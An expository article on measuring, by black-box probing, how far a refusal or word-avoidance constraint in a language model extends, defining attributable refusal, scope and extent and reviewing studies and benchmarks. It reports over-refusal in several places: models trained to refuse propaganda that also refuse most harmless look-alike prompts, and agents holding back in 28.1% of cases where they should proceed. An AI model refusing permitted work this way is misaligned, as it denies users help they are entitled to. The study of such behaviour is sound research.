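# Estimating the Scope of a Learned Behavioural Constraint in Language Models by Black-Box Probing

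## What the scope of a constraint is

Developers commonly train or instruct language models to hold back on certain requests. A model may decline to explain how to build a weapon, avoid discussing a named politician, or leave a particular word out of its answers. A constraint is any learned or instructed tendency to refuse, avoid or omit something in this way.

In black-box probing, a tester studies a constraint by sending the model test prompts, or probes, and reading the replies, without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activations or its training data. Outside researchers, journalists and regulators mostly have only this kind of access to commercial models. One probe can show that the model refuses one request. It is much harder to determine the constraint's scope, which is how far the refusals extend beyond that request.

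Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant that the developer has trained not to discuss one living author's lawsuit. A reader who does not know this asks about the lawsuit and gets a refusal. The reader cannot tell from that reply alone what the assistant avoids. It may avoid only the lawsuit, or it may also avoid the author's other affairs (such as a quarrel with a publisher), lawsuits involving other authors, or law in general. These possibilities do not form a single nested series, because a constraint can extend to everything about the author without extending to everything about courts, and vice versa.

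In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) introduced the term refusal discovery for the general task of finding every topic that a model refuses to discuss. A list of refused topics is too coarse for the library because the assistant can refuse some requests within a topic and answer others. The list also doesn't separate the refusals that this constraint causes from those the assistant would have made anyway.

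### Where a constraint can sit

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) lists the places where a developer or a government can enforce censorship in a language model, and the list applies to constraints in general. The first is training, where the developer puts the constraint into the model's weights by filtering the texts it learns from, fine-tuning it on sample refusals, or rewarding the replies that people prefer. The second is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator puts before the user's conversation. Deleting the relevant instruction removes the constraint. The third is an external filter, a separate program that inspects the prompt or the reply and blocks it. In that case, the model itself may have no constraint.

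Refusals from an external filter and refusals the model has learned can look the same to the user, though filters sometimes leave traces. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about political figures, some refusals were API errors and others were canned text, both of which suggest a guardrail outside the model. Every model also wrote refusals in its own words. An estimate that mixes the two kinds will be wrong about what the model has learned.

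Where a constraint is applied can affect its scope, even when the rule is word for word the same. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play Taboo in Italian, a party game in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. When the prompt listed the forbidden words and told Google's Gemma 3 4B to avoid them and their derivatives, 91.2% of its descriptions kept the rules. This rose to 98.5% when the experimenters instead prevented the model from generating the forbidden words by setting the probability of matching word fragments to zero. But this also blocked legitimate words that would have suited the description and only shared a root with a forbidden word. The block was therefore stricter than the prompt on the listed words and also excluded more words outside the list.

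### Intended, trained and behavioural scope

The scope of a constraint in the weights can mean three things. The intended scope is what the rule is meant to cover, which for the library is the one lawsuit. The trained scope is the examples from which the model learned the rule, perhaps a few hundred questions about the lawsuit, each paired with a polite refusal. The behavioural scope is the set of prompts on which the finished model holds back. A developer may publish the intended scope but will rarely publish the trained scope. Black-box probing measures only the behavioural scope.

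The three can easily differ. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) intended models to do a few permitted tasks and refuse everything else. For training, they supplied examples of permitted requests and of requests to reject, then measured refusals on kinds of task that appeared in neither set. In one comparison, on classification and text-generation tasks, a model given only a system prompt refused 70% of requests from the listed reject tasks and 42% of requests from unlisted tasks, all of which it should have refused. Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal representation of unwanted requests, raised these rates to 100% and 79%. Under both methods, the model also refused about 10% of permitted requests. The scope of the behaviour therefore left out some requests the model was meant to refuse and included some permitted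 ones.

Learned refusals can also be mostly limited to questions like the training examples. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained a Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions of a kind that it tended to answer with invented facts. The model then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that drew invented answers of a different kind. Refusals can spread widely too, but the evidence for that needs separate treatment. The scope of a refusal can't be inferred from the rule or the examples, so it has to be measured.

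### Attributable refusal, scope and extent

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. The basic quantity is therefore a rate. Let r1(x) be the refusal rate on prompt x, the share of repeated replies in which the model with the constraint refuses. Let r0(x) be the rate that the same model would show without the constraint. The attributable refusal is the difference:

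d(x) = r1(x) − r0(x)

The difference r1 − r0, where r1 is the model's refusal rate with the constraint and r0 is its rate without it, runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.9 means that the constraint adds 90 refusals per 100 replies, and a negative value means that the model refuses less with the constraint than without it. The tester can observe r1 directly but needs a stand-in for the unconstrained model to estimate r0, which causes much of the difficulty in estimating scope.

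Some invented figures for the library assistant show what the subtraction does.

| Kind of question | r1 | r0 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's lawsuit | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| The author's other affairs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Other authors' lawsuits | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Requests for legal advice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The constraint added refusals only on the lawsuit. The assistant was already reluctant to give legal advice or gossip about living people. A tester who had only the r1 column would see refusals everywhere, most of them near the law, and could easily report, wrongly, that the assistant avoids legal subjects.

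The scope at a threshold t is the set of prompts x for which d(x) is at least t. At t = 0.5, the library's scope consists of questions about the lawsuit. The boundary is the region of prompts where d crosses the threshold. The choice of t is a convention, and a report of scope is incomplete without it. For example, if a constraint adds refusals to 30% of replies on some group of prompts, that group is inside the scope at t = 0.2 but outside it at t = 0.5.

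Scope is a set, and people often want a single number. The extent of a constraint is the average of d over a stated distribution of prompts D:

E(D) = Σ p(x) · d(x)

where p(x) is the share of prompt x in D. The distribution belongs to the definition. Suppose that d is 0.9 on questions about the lawsuit and 0 on everything else. In a test set where 20% of the prompts concern the lawsuit, the extent is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18%. In the library's ordinary traffic perhaps one question in a thousand concerns it, and the extent is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or 0.09%. The assistant is the same in both cases and the figures differ by a factor of 200. Testers naturally load their test sets with sensitive prompts, because that is where they expect to find something, so a bare "18% of prompts" from such a set gives no idea of how often an ordinary user will meet the constraint.

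### Rules that forbid a word

Some constraints forbid a word rather than a subject, and then no reply need look like a refusal. The formulas still work if r1 and r0 stand for the share of replies that leave the word out. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured something very close to this. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. P0 is the model's probability of giving the word without the ban and P1 its probability with it. The share of replies that leave the word out is one minus these, so

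d = (1 − P1) − (1 − P0) = P0 − P1

which is Rana's own measure of suppression.

It follows that d can never exceed P0, because a ban cannot lower a word's probability below zero. Where P0 was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on the 465 prompts where the model's most likely answer obeyed it and by 0.19 on the 438 where it did not, an average of about 0.56. Where P0 was below 0.2, the ban lowered the probability by 0.02 on the 942 prompts where the most likely answer obeyed it and raised it by 0.41 on the 62 where it did not, an average of roughly zero. On those 62 prompts, naming the forbidden word seems to have led the model to use it. These results are for one model and one-word answers, so the sizes of the changes may differ elsewhere, but the limit on d still applies because it is arithmetic.

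For such rules, it helps to report both d and the share of would-be violations that the constraint prevents, which is d divided by 1 − r0. In the Taboo experiment, 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions kept the rules when it wasn't told of any forbidden words, and 91.2% did when the prompt included the ban. So d is 57 percentage points, and the ban prevented about 87% of the violations expected in 66% of descriptions without it. Attributing the whole 91.2% to the ban would overstate its effect by more than half.

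### What scope does not measure

Scope is separate from strength, which is how large d is on the prompts inside the scope. Extent combines the two. A constraint with d = 0.9 on a fifth of the prompts and d = 0 on the rest has an extent of 18%, and so does a weak constraint with d = 0.18 on every prompt. At a threshold of 0.5, the first constraint's scope is a fifth of the prompts, while the second's is empty.

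A constraint's scope is also different from its resistance to rewording. The assistant may refuse to answer "What is the author being sued for?" but agree to summarise the court filing. Because scope is a set of prompts, the first request is then inside it and the second is outside, even though both seek the same information. The number of prompts a constraint covers doesn't determine how easily a user can get around it by rewording.

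The same reasoning shows why topics are a poor unit for describing a constraint's scope. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes prompt pairs that keep a named event or institution fixed and change only what the user wants, from a factual explanation to advocacy or persuasion. If a model gives the explanation but refuses the advocacy, we can't simply say that it does or doesn't refuse the topic. Other test prompts in the paper put an alarming word in a harmless setting, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "liquidate" in venture capital, and would reveal a constraint triggered by vocabulary.

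Finally, d does not show whether a refusal is right. Over-refusal, the refusal of a request that the developer's own rules would allow, can only be judged against those rules. Motive is even harder to infer, because a refusal that serves to suppress politically sensitive content, which Yadav and colleagues classify as censorship, can read exactly like one produced by a safety policy.

### A published rule: goblins in Codex

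One real rule to try the definitions on comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 28 April 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted it from Codex's base instructions for GPT-5.5. The rule starts with a list, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", adds the catch-all "or other animals or creatures", and makes an exception for anything "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* pointed out that the line occurs twice in the published prompt.

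The next day OpenAI explained its origin in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out the previous November. The cause was the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which one reward signal favoured replies with creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" above replies to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt, and replies with creature words ended up in later training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. The line in the Codex prompt was an instructed constraint that OpenAI used to patch the learned habit.

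On any sensible reading, the programming language Python falls outside the rule, even though the catch-all covers animals, because the language is not a snake. A user of a coding tool who asks about Python has made it relevant anyway. The "pigeonhole principle" is a harder case because pigeons are on the list. The principle is the theorem that if there are more items than boxes, some box must hold at least two, and it is natural to mention when a user asks why two files can have the same checksum. Naming the theorem is arguably not talking about pigeons, but illustrating it with actual pigeons, as textbooks do, arguably is, and it is unclear whether the birds are then "absolutely and unambiguously" relevant. A mechanical ban of the Taboo kind, with "pigeon" on its list, would block "pigeonhole" regardless of its meaning or relevance.

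Lawyers have long dealt with lists that end in a catch-all, and one old canon limits the catch-all to things of the same kind as those listed. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that current methods for aligning AI systems with written rules have no comparable way to handle ambiguity, and reports some early success with prompts modelled on the canons courts use to read statutes. In this case, OpenAI's account indicates what the six listed creatures have in common: OpenAI identified them as verbal tics, whereas it found most uses of "frog" legitimate. The rule's wording covers frogs but its purpose mostly doesn't, so even the intended scope is unclear at the edges before the model is tested.

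Even a perfectly clear text would not settle the behaviour. Rana's model broke an unambiguous ban in 5% of samples where its inclination towards the word was weak and in 44% where it was strong. For Codex, we do not know r0, the rate at which GPT-5.5 leaves creatures out when nothing tells it to. There are hints that unprompted mentions were common enough to annoy people. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces a post by the academic Ethan Mollick, who inferred from the line's presence that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. Gizmodo describes chat logs in which a GPT-5.5 agent, running in other software, used the word several times in a day. Neither source gives a rate, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that raw frequency is not enough to identify a tic without a matched baseline for the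 genre.

The baseline also depends heavily on which users' conversations are counted. OpenAI reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. A ban on goblins would have a large extent over Nerdy conversations and a very small one over the others.

Codex is unusual because an outsider can measure r0 directly. OpenAI published a command that starts the agent with every line containing "goblins" removed from its instructions, leaving the weights and the rest of the prompt unchanged. An outsider can therefore test whether Codex avoids "pigeonhole principle" by repeatedly asking it questions whose natural answer contains the phrase, both with and without those lines.

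## How far trained constraints really spread

An outsider can measure r0 for the goblin rule by deleting a few lines from a prompt, but a constraint trained into a model's weights is harder to remove. Researchers who train the constraint themselves can measure r0 by giving the same probes to a copy of the model saved before the training. They also know exactly which examples they trained on, so they can test how far the constraint spreads beyond those examples. The spread differed greatly across three experiments from 2026.

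### Refusals that fade with distance

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, fine-tuned a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model, all open-weight with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to refuse 47 harmful requests. Before and after the tuning, they gave each model 2,999 other harmful requests from the same dataset, ten times each. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a compliance or ambiguous, and the researchers excluded the ambiguous ones. The average refusal rate rose from 30% to 81% for Llama, from 12% to 86% for Mistral and from 29% to 74% for Qwen.

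The 47 examples clearly affected many requests that were not among them. To find out which, the researchers used embedding distance. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text. These can be condensed into a single list, called an embedding, which gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Prompts that resemble each other in meaning or form tend to lie close together in that space. If φ(x) is the embedding of a test prompt x and T is the set of training prompts, the distance is

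z(x) = min ‖φ(x) − φ(q)‖ over all q in T

which is the straight-line distance from x to its nearest training prompt. The researchers rescaled it so that the closest test prompt had a distance of 0 and the farthest a distance of 1.

Refusal fell as this distance grew. On the version of the measure with the clearest pattern, the tuned Llama refused nearly all of the nearest prompts and about 22% of the distant ones. Qwen's rate fell from 87% to 26%, and Mistral's from 96% to 57%. The steepness depends on how the numbers are condensed into an embedding. When the researchers used only the prompt's last word fragment, Llama's rate fell from 89% to 49%, and a third version gave only weak evidence of any fall for Mistral. The distances also came from inside the models, which a black-box tester can't see. The tester would have to compute them with some other embedding model, which might order the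 prompts differently.

These levels are values of r1, so they include refusals that the tuning didn't cause. Llama refused 22% of distant prompts after the tuning, which is below its average of 30% before, so the tuning may have added no refusals there. (The 30% covers near and distant prompts together, so subtracting it from the 22% would be wrong.) Mistral refused 57% of distant prompts, so far above its earlier average of 12% that the tuning probably caused some of those refusals. The same 47 examples seem to have produced a wider constraint in Mistral than in Llama.

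The averages also depend heavily on the choice of test prompts. Wang and colleagues selected 2,615 of the 2,999 because they were close to the training prompts on some measure, and drew only 384 at random. The average increases of 45 to 74 percentage points were therefore measured mostly on prompts similar to the training examples. A random sample of harmful requests would probably have given smaller increases.

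All 2,999 prompts were harmful, so a developer would presumably have wanted the model to refuse all of them. The evidence on harmless requests is thin. In the main runs, each tuned model refused at most one of 30 harmless prompts, but one refusal in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17% (the upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval). The 30 prompts also lacked the alarming wording that tends to trigger mistaken refusals.

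### Political refusals that spread to harmless requests

*Safety for Whom?* did test alarming wording, after training on a far larger scale. It aimed to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion, while still answering factual questions about the same politics. One run trained the model on about 40,000 manipulative requests, each paired with a refusal, and on no harmless requests.

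After four passes through these data, the model refused 85% of test requests for political manipulation, up from 9%. It also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which only look dangerous, up from 2%. So d was about 0.75 on the intended target and 0.72 on requests that the researchers wanted the model to answer. The refusals also spread to other kinds of harm. On three general benchmarks of harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies fell from 26% to 0.1%.

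Similarity of topic does not explain this pattern well. The researchers also held out 1,539 of their prompt pairs, each made up of a manipulative prompt and a harmless one on the same subject. After twelve passes, and averaged over two training runs, the model refused 96% of the manipulative prompts, 64% of their harmless partners and 70% of XSTest. The harmless partners share subjects with the training examples, but the model refused them no more often than it refused prompts from XSTest, a general test. It may have learned to refuse whatever looks objectionable. The tests did not include plainly innocent requests, such as asking for a recipe, so the refusals may have spread even further.

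The researchers' main remedy was to add about 5,000 harmless partners, with ordinary answers, to the training data. In this run, which was separate from the one with the 74%, refusal of held-out harmless partners fell from 33% to 4%, while refusal of the manipulative prompts fell from 92% to 88%. The same kind of addition reduced refusal of harmless partners from 82% to 29% in a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1.

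But the paired examples repaired only the part of the boundary they covered. In the matched comparison of the two models, the refusal rate on XSTest stayed at 13% for Qwen3-8B and went from 18% to 19% for the R1 version. General harmless requests reduced XSTest refusals more, especially when the model's own answers to them replaced answers from an outside source. Switching to the model's own answers cut refusals from 15% to 5% in one recipe and from 25% to 4% in another.

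The narrower constraints also prevented fewer unsafe replies. By the end of training, two of the models trained with added harmless examples refused only 3% and 9% of XSTest prompts, but they gave unsafe replies to 21% and 19% of the general harmful requests, not far below the untrained model's 26%. The model that refused 70% of XSTest prompts gave almost no unsafe replies. The training recipes differ in several ways, so these results can't isolate the effect of any one difference. They do suggest that the over-refusal and the general safety gain both came from the constraint spreading widely, and that the added examples removed much of both.

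None of these figures has a confidence interval. Repeating three of the recipes with a second random seed changed the XSTest refusal rate by up to 8 percentage points. Variation of that size could account for much of the difference between 5% and 15%, but little of the rise from 2% to 74%.

### Five forbidden ingredients

A constraint on a model's own choices can also spread to its descriptions of what other people do. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. For 100 new dishes, the model was then asked which ingredients it would personally choose and which a professional chef would typically use in a traditional version. The training changed its answers about the chef, so the constraint was not limited to the model's own cooking.

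Agarwal trained separate copies in two ways. For supervised tuning, he had the model write recipes for 900 dishes, mechanically replaced each forbidden ingredient (such as butter with olive oil), and trained the model on the corrected recipes. For reward-based training, the model wrote eight recipes for each dish, and each recipe's score was the share of the five forbidden ingredients it left out. A recipe with garlic but none of the other four scored 0.8. The training made recipes with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

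Both methods worked on the model's own choices. The share of ingredient lists free of all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But the share of answers that correctly gave the chef at least one of the five fell from 93% to 36% after supervised tuning and to 14% after reward-based training. In the table, r0 and r1 are the shares of lists with none of the five:

| Question | Training | r0 | r1 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
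| The model's own choice | Supervised | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| The model's own choice | Reward-based | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| A professional chef's choice | Supervised | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| A professional chef's choice | Reward-based | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

At a threshold of 0.5, questions about the chef are within the scope under both methods. A tester who asked only for recipes would miss this part of the constraint.

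The design of the reward helps explain the result. The score counts missing words, regardless of whose cooking the text describes. Nothing in the training rewarded the word "garlic" in any context, so the model could raise its score by making the word less likely wherever food came up. Only a mild penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged this. The supervised examples didn't distinguish between framings either, but they were whole recipes full of ordinary cooking knowledge. Agarwal suggests that imitating them preserved more of what the model could say about chefs. He had expected the opposite result, and his explanation remains a conjecture because supervised tuning also involved more training, with three passes over 900 dishes compared with one pass over 300 for the reward.

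An obvious fix is to make the reward depend on the framing. Agarwal tried this by rewarding the model for leaving the ingredients out when the question concerned its own cooking and for including them when it concerned a chef's. One reward encouraged the same words that the other discouraged, and throughout training, when one score rose, the other tended to fall. The finished model included the ingredients almost everywhere, leaving all five out of its own list for only 3% of dishes. Such a reward might still work with more training or a better design, but in this experiment the blanket constraint was much easier to teach than the selective one.

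The trained models were also bad at naming their constraint. When Agarwal asked which extra ingredients a traditional chef would use but the model would avoid, the untrained model named 0.48 of the five on average. The figure fell to 0.16 after supervised tuning and 0.07 after reward-based training. In another run, he added 20 examples listing all five ingredients to the supervised data, and the figure was still 0.16. The same suppression seems to explain this, since a model that has become unlikely to produce the word "butter" is also unlikely to produce it in a list of things to avoid. Asking the model for its forbidden words would have suggested hardly any constraint, even though its answers about which ingredients it would use matched its recipes fairly well.

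Agarwal's attempt to predict which ingredients would be missing from a recipe shows why absence should be treated cautiously as evidence of a constraint. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer across all ingredients. But some ingredients are missing far more often than others. Garlic is missing from 19% of recipes and heavy cream from 94%. Always guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient, regardless of the dish, is right 77.4% of the time, and the classifier improved on that baseline by 6.4 points.

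Even this gain may have little to do with the constraint. It came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, which many dishes never call for. A Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce whether or not anyone has trained the model to avoid it, so the classifier may have picked up the cuisine. (The 19% for garlic is also hard to square with a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time, and Agarwal does not explain the discrepancy. The lesson about baselines doesn't depend on it.)

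### What makes the spread narrow or wide

The three experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show what causes wide spread. Some studies have varied one factor at a time, and the variety of refused examples is among the better-tested factors. Yunis and colleagues trained models to reject everything outside a few permitted tasks. After supervised tuning, the models refused 95% to 99% of requests from the kinds of task in the training set, but only 28% to 52% of requests from other kinds. The 28% figure is lower than the refusal rate with the system prompt alone, although results varied so much between tasks that the difference may be due to chance. When the researchers added more kinds of rejected task to the training set, supervised tuning led to markedly more refusals on unfamiliar kinds.

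The training method also mattered. Circuit Breakers did better than supervised tuning when the rejected examples were all alike. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

Harmless examples in the training data can narrow a constraint, as the political experiment showed. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from older chat models. The models were fine-tuned on 500 prompts, of which 200 were harmful, 200 were plainly harmless and 100 were harmless but suspicious-looking. On a hard test set of suspicious-looking requests, the share answered rose from 26% to 66% for Llama 2 7B and from 20% to 59% for the 13B version. It fell slightly for Gemma 7B, from 62% to 58%, so the remedy doesn't always work. Because these models had already had safety training, the experiment shows that harmless examples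 can shrink an existing constraint, but not how the constraint first became wide.

Chen and colleagues also propose a mechanism for the spread. Each training example produces a gradient, a direction in which to change the weights to make the desired reply more likely. In their measurements on Llama 2 7B, the gradients from harmful examples were very similar to each other, so their effects add up. They were also more similar to the gradients that would teach the model to refuse harmless prompts that look suspicious than to those that would teach it to answer them. Training on harmful examples would then push the model towards refusing these harmless prompts too, even if every label was correct. The researchers prove that this happens for a small enough step when the similarity is strong enough, but they only argue that this condition is likely to hold in practice. Their conjecture fits the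 political experiment, in which every training example was a refusal.

Agarwal's five ingredients are the only evidence that a reward score given without regard to framing widens a constraint. His account is plausible, but nobody has shown that it applies to refusals of whole requests.

More training can widen a constraint up to a point. Wang and colleagues varied how many times they repeated their 47 prompts. With 200 training examples, each model's average refusal rate on the held-out prompts rose by at most about 4 points. With 1,600 examples, or about 34 repetitions of each prompt, it rose by 45 to 74 points. Qwen's refusal rate hardly changed until 800 examples and then rose sharply. In the political experiment, however, refusal on XSTest was about the same after twelve passes as after four. Four passes over 40,000 prompts is about a hundred times as many training examples as Wang and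 colleagues used, which may partly explain why the political refusals spread so widely. No experiment has varied the amount of training over that range while keeping everything else fixed.

The evidence has other limits. The models have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and commercial developers train much larger ones on far more varied data. Four of the five papers are preprints, and the fifth, by Yunis and colleagues, appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. Wang and colleagues used a single model to label refusals, as did the political experiment. Agarwal searched for the forbidden words automatically, which can count "peanut butter" as a use of "butter". Labelling and search errors could shift the rates by several points but are unlikely to explain the largest changes.

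A wide estimate of scope can therefore be correct. Political training caused the Qwen model to refuse even harmless, unrelated requests. The evidence is that the model refused only 2% of such requests before the training, a baseline that outsiders testing a commercial model rarely have. Without it, a tester who knew only that the developers wanted the model to refuse propaganda might well dismiss these refusals as noise or ordinary caution.

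## How black-box tests look for the boundary

A black-box estimate of scope depends heavily on which prompts the tester sends. In published tests, researchers choose prompts in four main ways: from a fixed list, in a series of steps, from a written rule, or through an automated search. These methods measure different quantities, and none of them can show which refusals are attributable to the learned constraint without a comparison model.

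### Fixed sets of look-alike prompts

XSTest, which supplied the 250 safe prompts in the political experiment, contains safe prompts that look dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them. A pair in this style might be "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a cash machine?" OR-Bench is a larger set built on the same idea, and its hardest safe prompts form a subset called OR-Bench-Hard.

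A tester sends every prompt in the set, labels each reply as a refusal or not, and obtains two numbers. H is the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe prompts that it refuses. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell two kinds of stimulus apart from how readily they give one of the answers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the theory to refusals on XSTest and on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The standard formulas are

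d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. The discriminability d′ (no relation to the attributable refusal d) is large when the model refuses unsafe prompts and answers safe ones. The criterion c is negative when the model leans towards refusing everything.

Suppose model A refuses 95% of unsafe prompts and 5% of safe ones, while model B refuses 99% and 20%. Their d′ values are close, at 3.3 for A and 3.2 for B, so they tell the two kinds of prompt apart about equally well. But c is 0 for A and −0.74 for B, which means B refuses more readily. As the paper's title indicates, changing the system prompt mostly changes how readily a model refuses.

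Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public sets to six current commercial chat models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they refused very few of the safe prompts in the older over-refusal sets. OR-Bench-Hard still draws refusals, but many of them come from outside the model. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of its prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Counting both as learned refusals would overstate the model's own rate almost fourfold.

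Models do worse on a newer test set about actions. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests AI agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, in situations where they should either proceed or hold back. Across 30 test conditions, the agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Both kinds of case are necessary because a program that always proceeds would be right 52.8% of the time. The designers built about half of the scenarios to provoke over-refusal, so 28.1% is not the rate users would see in ordinary work.

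A fixed set gives an average of r1 over prompts that somebody else chose. If a model refuses none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its refusal rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1.5%. That is useful, but it would not help the library's reader, because no general set contains questions about one author's lawsuit. A public set also becomes less useful as developers tune their models to it, which *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason to generate new test items for each evaluation.

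### Graded series

To find where refusals stop, a tester can start from a prompt that the model reliably refuses and move away from it in steps. The tester writes several prompts for each step, sends each one repeatedly, and works out the refusal rate at every step. Suppose that the library assistant's refusals fade gradually as questions move away from the lawsuit. The rates here are invented:

| Step | Example question | Refusal rate |
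|---|---|---|
| 0 | What is the author being sued for? | 95% |
| 1 | How has the lawsuit affected sales of the book? | 82% |
| 2 | Why did the publisher delay the second edition? | 50% |
| 3 | What has the author written since then? | 18% |
| 4 | What is the author's first novel about? | 5% |

A logistic curve, the usual choice for a rate that falls from near 1 to near 0, fits these figures well:

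r(k) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(k − m)))

Here k is the step, m is the midpoint (where the refusal rate is 50%), and s is the slope, which sets how abruptly refusals stop. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where it falls by s/4 per step. For the library, m = 2 and s = 1.5, so the steepest fall is about 37 percentage points per step. With the same midpoint and s = 6, the assistant would refuse nearly everything at step 1 and almost nothing at step 3.

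In this formula, the refusal rate approaches zero as prompts get more distant. If the model still refuses distant prompts at some rate b, the curve becomes b + (1 − b)/(1 + e^(s(k − m))), and m is the step at which the refusal rate is halfway between b and 1. Leaving b out makes the constraint look wider. For example, with b = 0.3 and the same m and s, the raw refusal rate does not fall to 50% until step 2.6.

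Existing sets of graded requests show what the steps can look like, though they are not designed for fitting such a curve. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests across ten topics and five levels of harm, each with two paraphrases. Every topic has ten requests at the middle level and five at each of the others, which puts the most data where a model's decision is likely to be least certain. The most harmful requests come from an older dataset, so a jump in refusals at the highest level could be partly due to a change in writing style.

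Muhamed and colleagues grade prompts by how badly a question or its supporting document has been damaged, rather than by subject matter. For example, they shorten "the East India Company" to "the company" when the document mentions both a British and a Dutch one. Each kind of damage has three intensities. A competent model should still answer at the lowest and refuse at the two higher ones. Several models check every altered item, including whether it reaches the intended intensity, and only items that all of them approve are kept. A tester grading distance from a forbidden subject would need a similar check, because otherwise the order of the steps is only the tester's opinion. Three steps can show whether a model refuses too readily or not readily enough, but they are too few to fit a slope with any confidence.

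The series also has to extend to prompts that the model usually answers. An unrelated benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* (2026), sorts biological research prompts into tiers, from benign upward. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of its replies to the benign tier and in 100% of its replies to the borderline tier above it. The midpoint therefore lies beyond the mildest prompts in the set, but the data don't show how far. These results can't distinguish a constraint that covers only biology from one that covers most of science.

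A midpoint also describes only one path away from the core. In the earlier library table, a series that moves from the author's lawsuit to other authors' lawsuits and then to legal advice has refusal rates of 95%, 10% and 60%. No falling curve fits those figures, because the rate rises at the last step, where the assistant is cautious about legal advice for another reason. Testers cannot compare midpoints between series either, because one tester may count two steps where another counts five.

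Averaging over the prompts at a step can also mislead. A refusal rate of 50% at step 2 may mean that the assistant refuses every prompt half the time, or that it always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the others. In the second case the boundary is sharp and divides the prompts within the step, but the fitted slope would be the same. The tester can tell these cases apart by looking at the refusal rate for each prompt.

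### Probes derived from a written rule

Some developers publish long specifications of how their models should behave, and a tester can turn these into probes. The tester splits the specification into statements specific enough to test, writes prompts that might lead a model to violate each one, and judges the replies against the specification. The library's rule about the lawsuit would yield at least two statements: the assistant declines to discuss the lawsuit, and it answers questions about the author's novels. Testing only the first would not reveal a constraint so wide that it also blocks questions about the novels.

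In 2026, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An auditing agent called Petri then held multi-turn adversarial conversations with each model, while a separate search looked for failures that a single message could trigger. The researchers checked the suspicious transcripts against the specification. Violation rates fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers could not determine whether the improvement came from training on the specifications, better training in general, or the models' ability to recognise a test.

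*SpecEval* follows a similar procedure and also checks the judging. It compares a developer's specification with the responses of the developer's model and with the verdicts that model gives as a judge. Disagreement can point to a rule that the model applies differently when judging than when responding.

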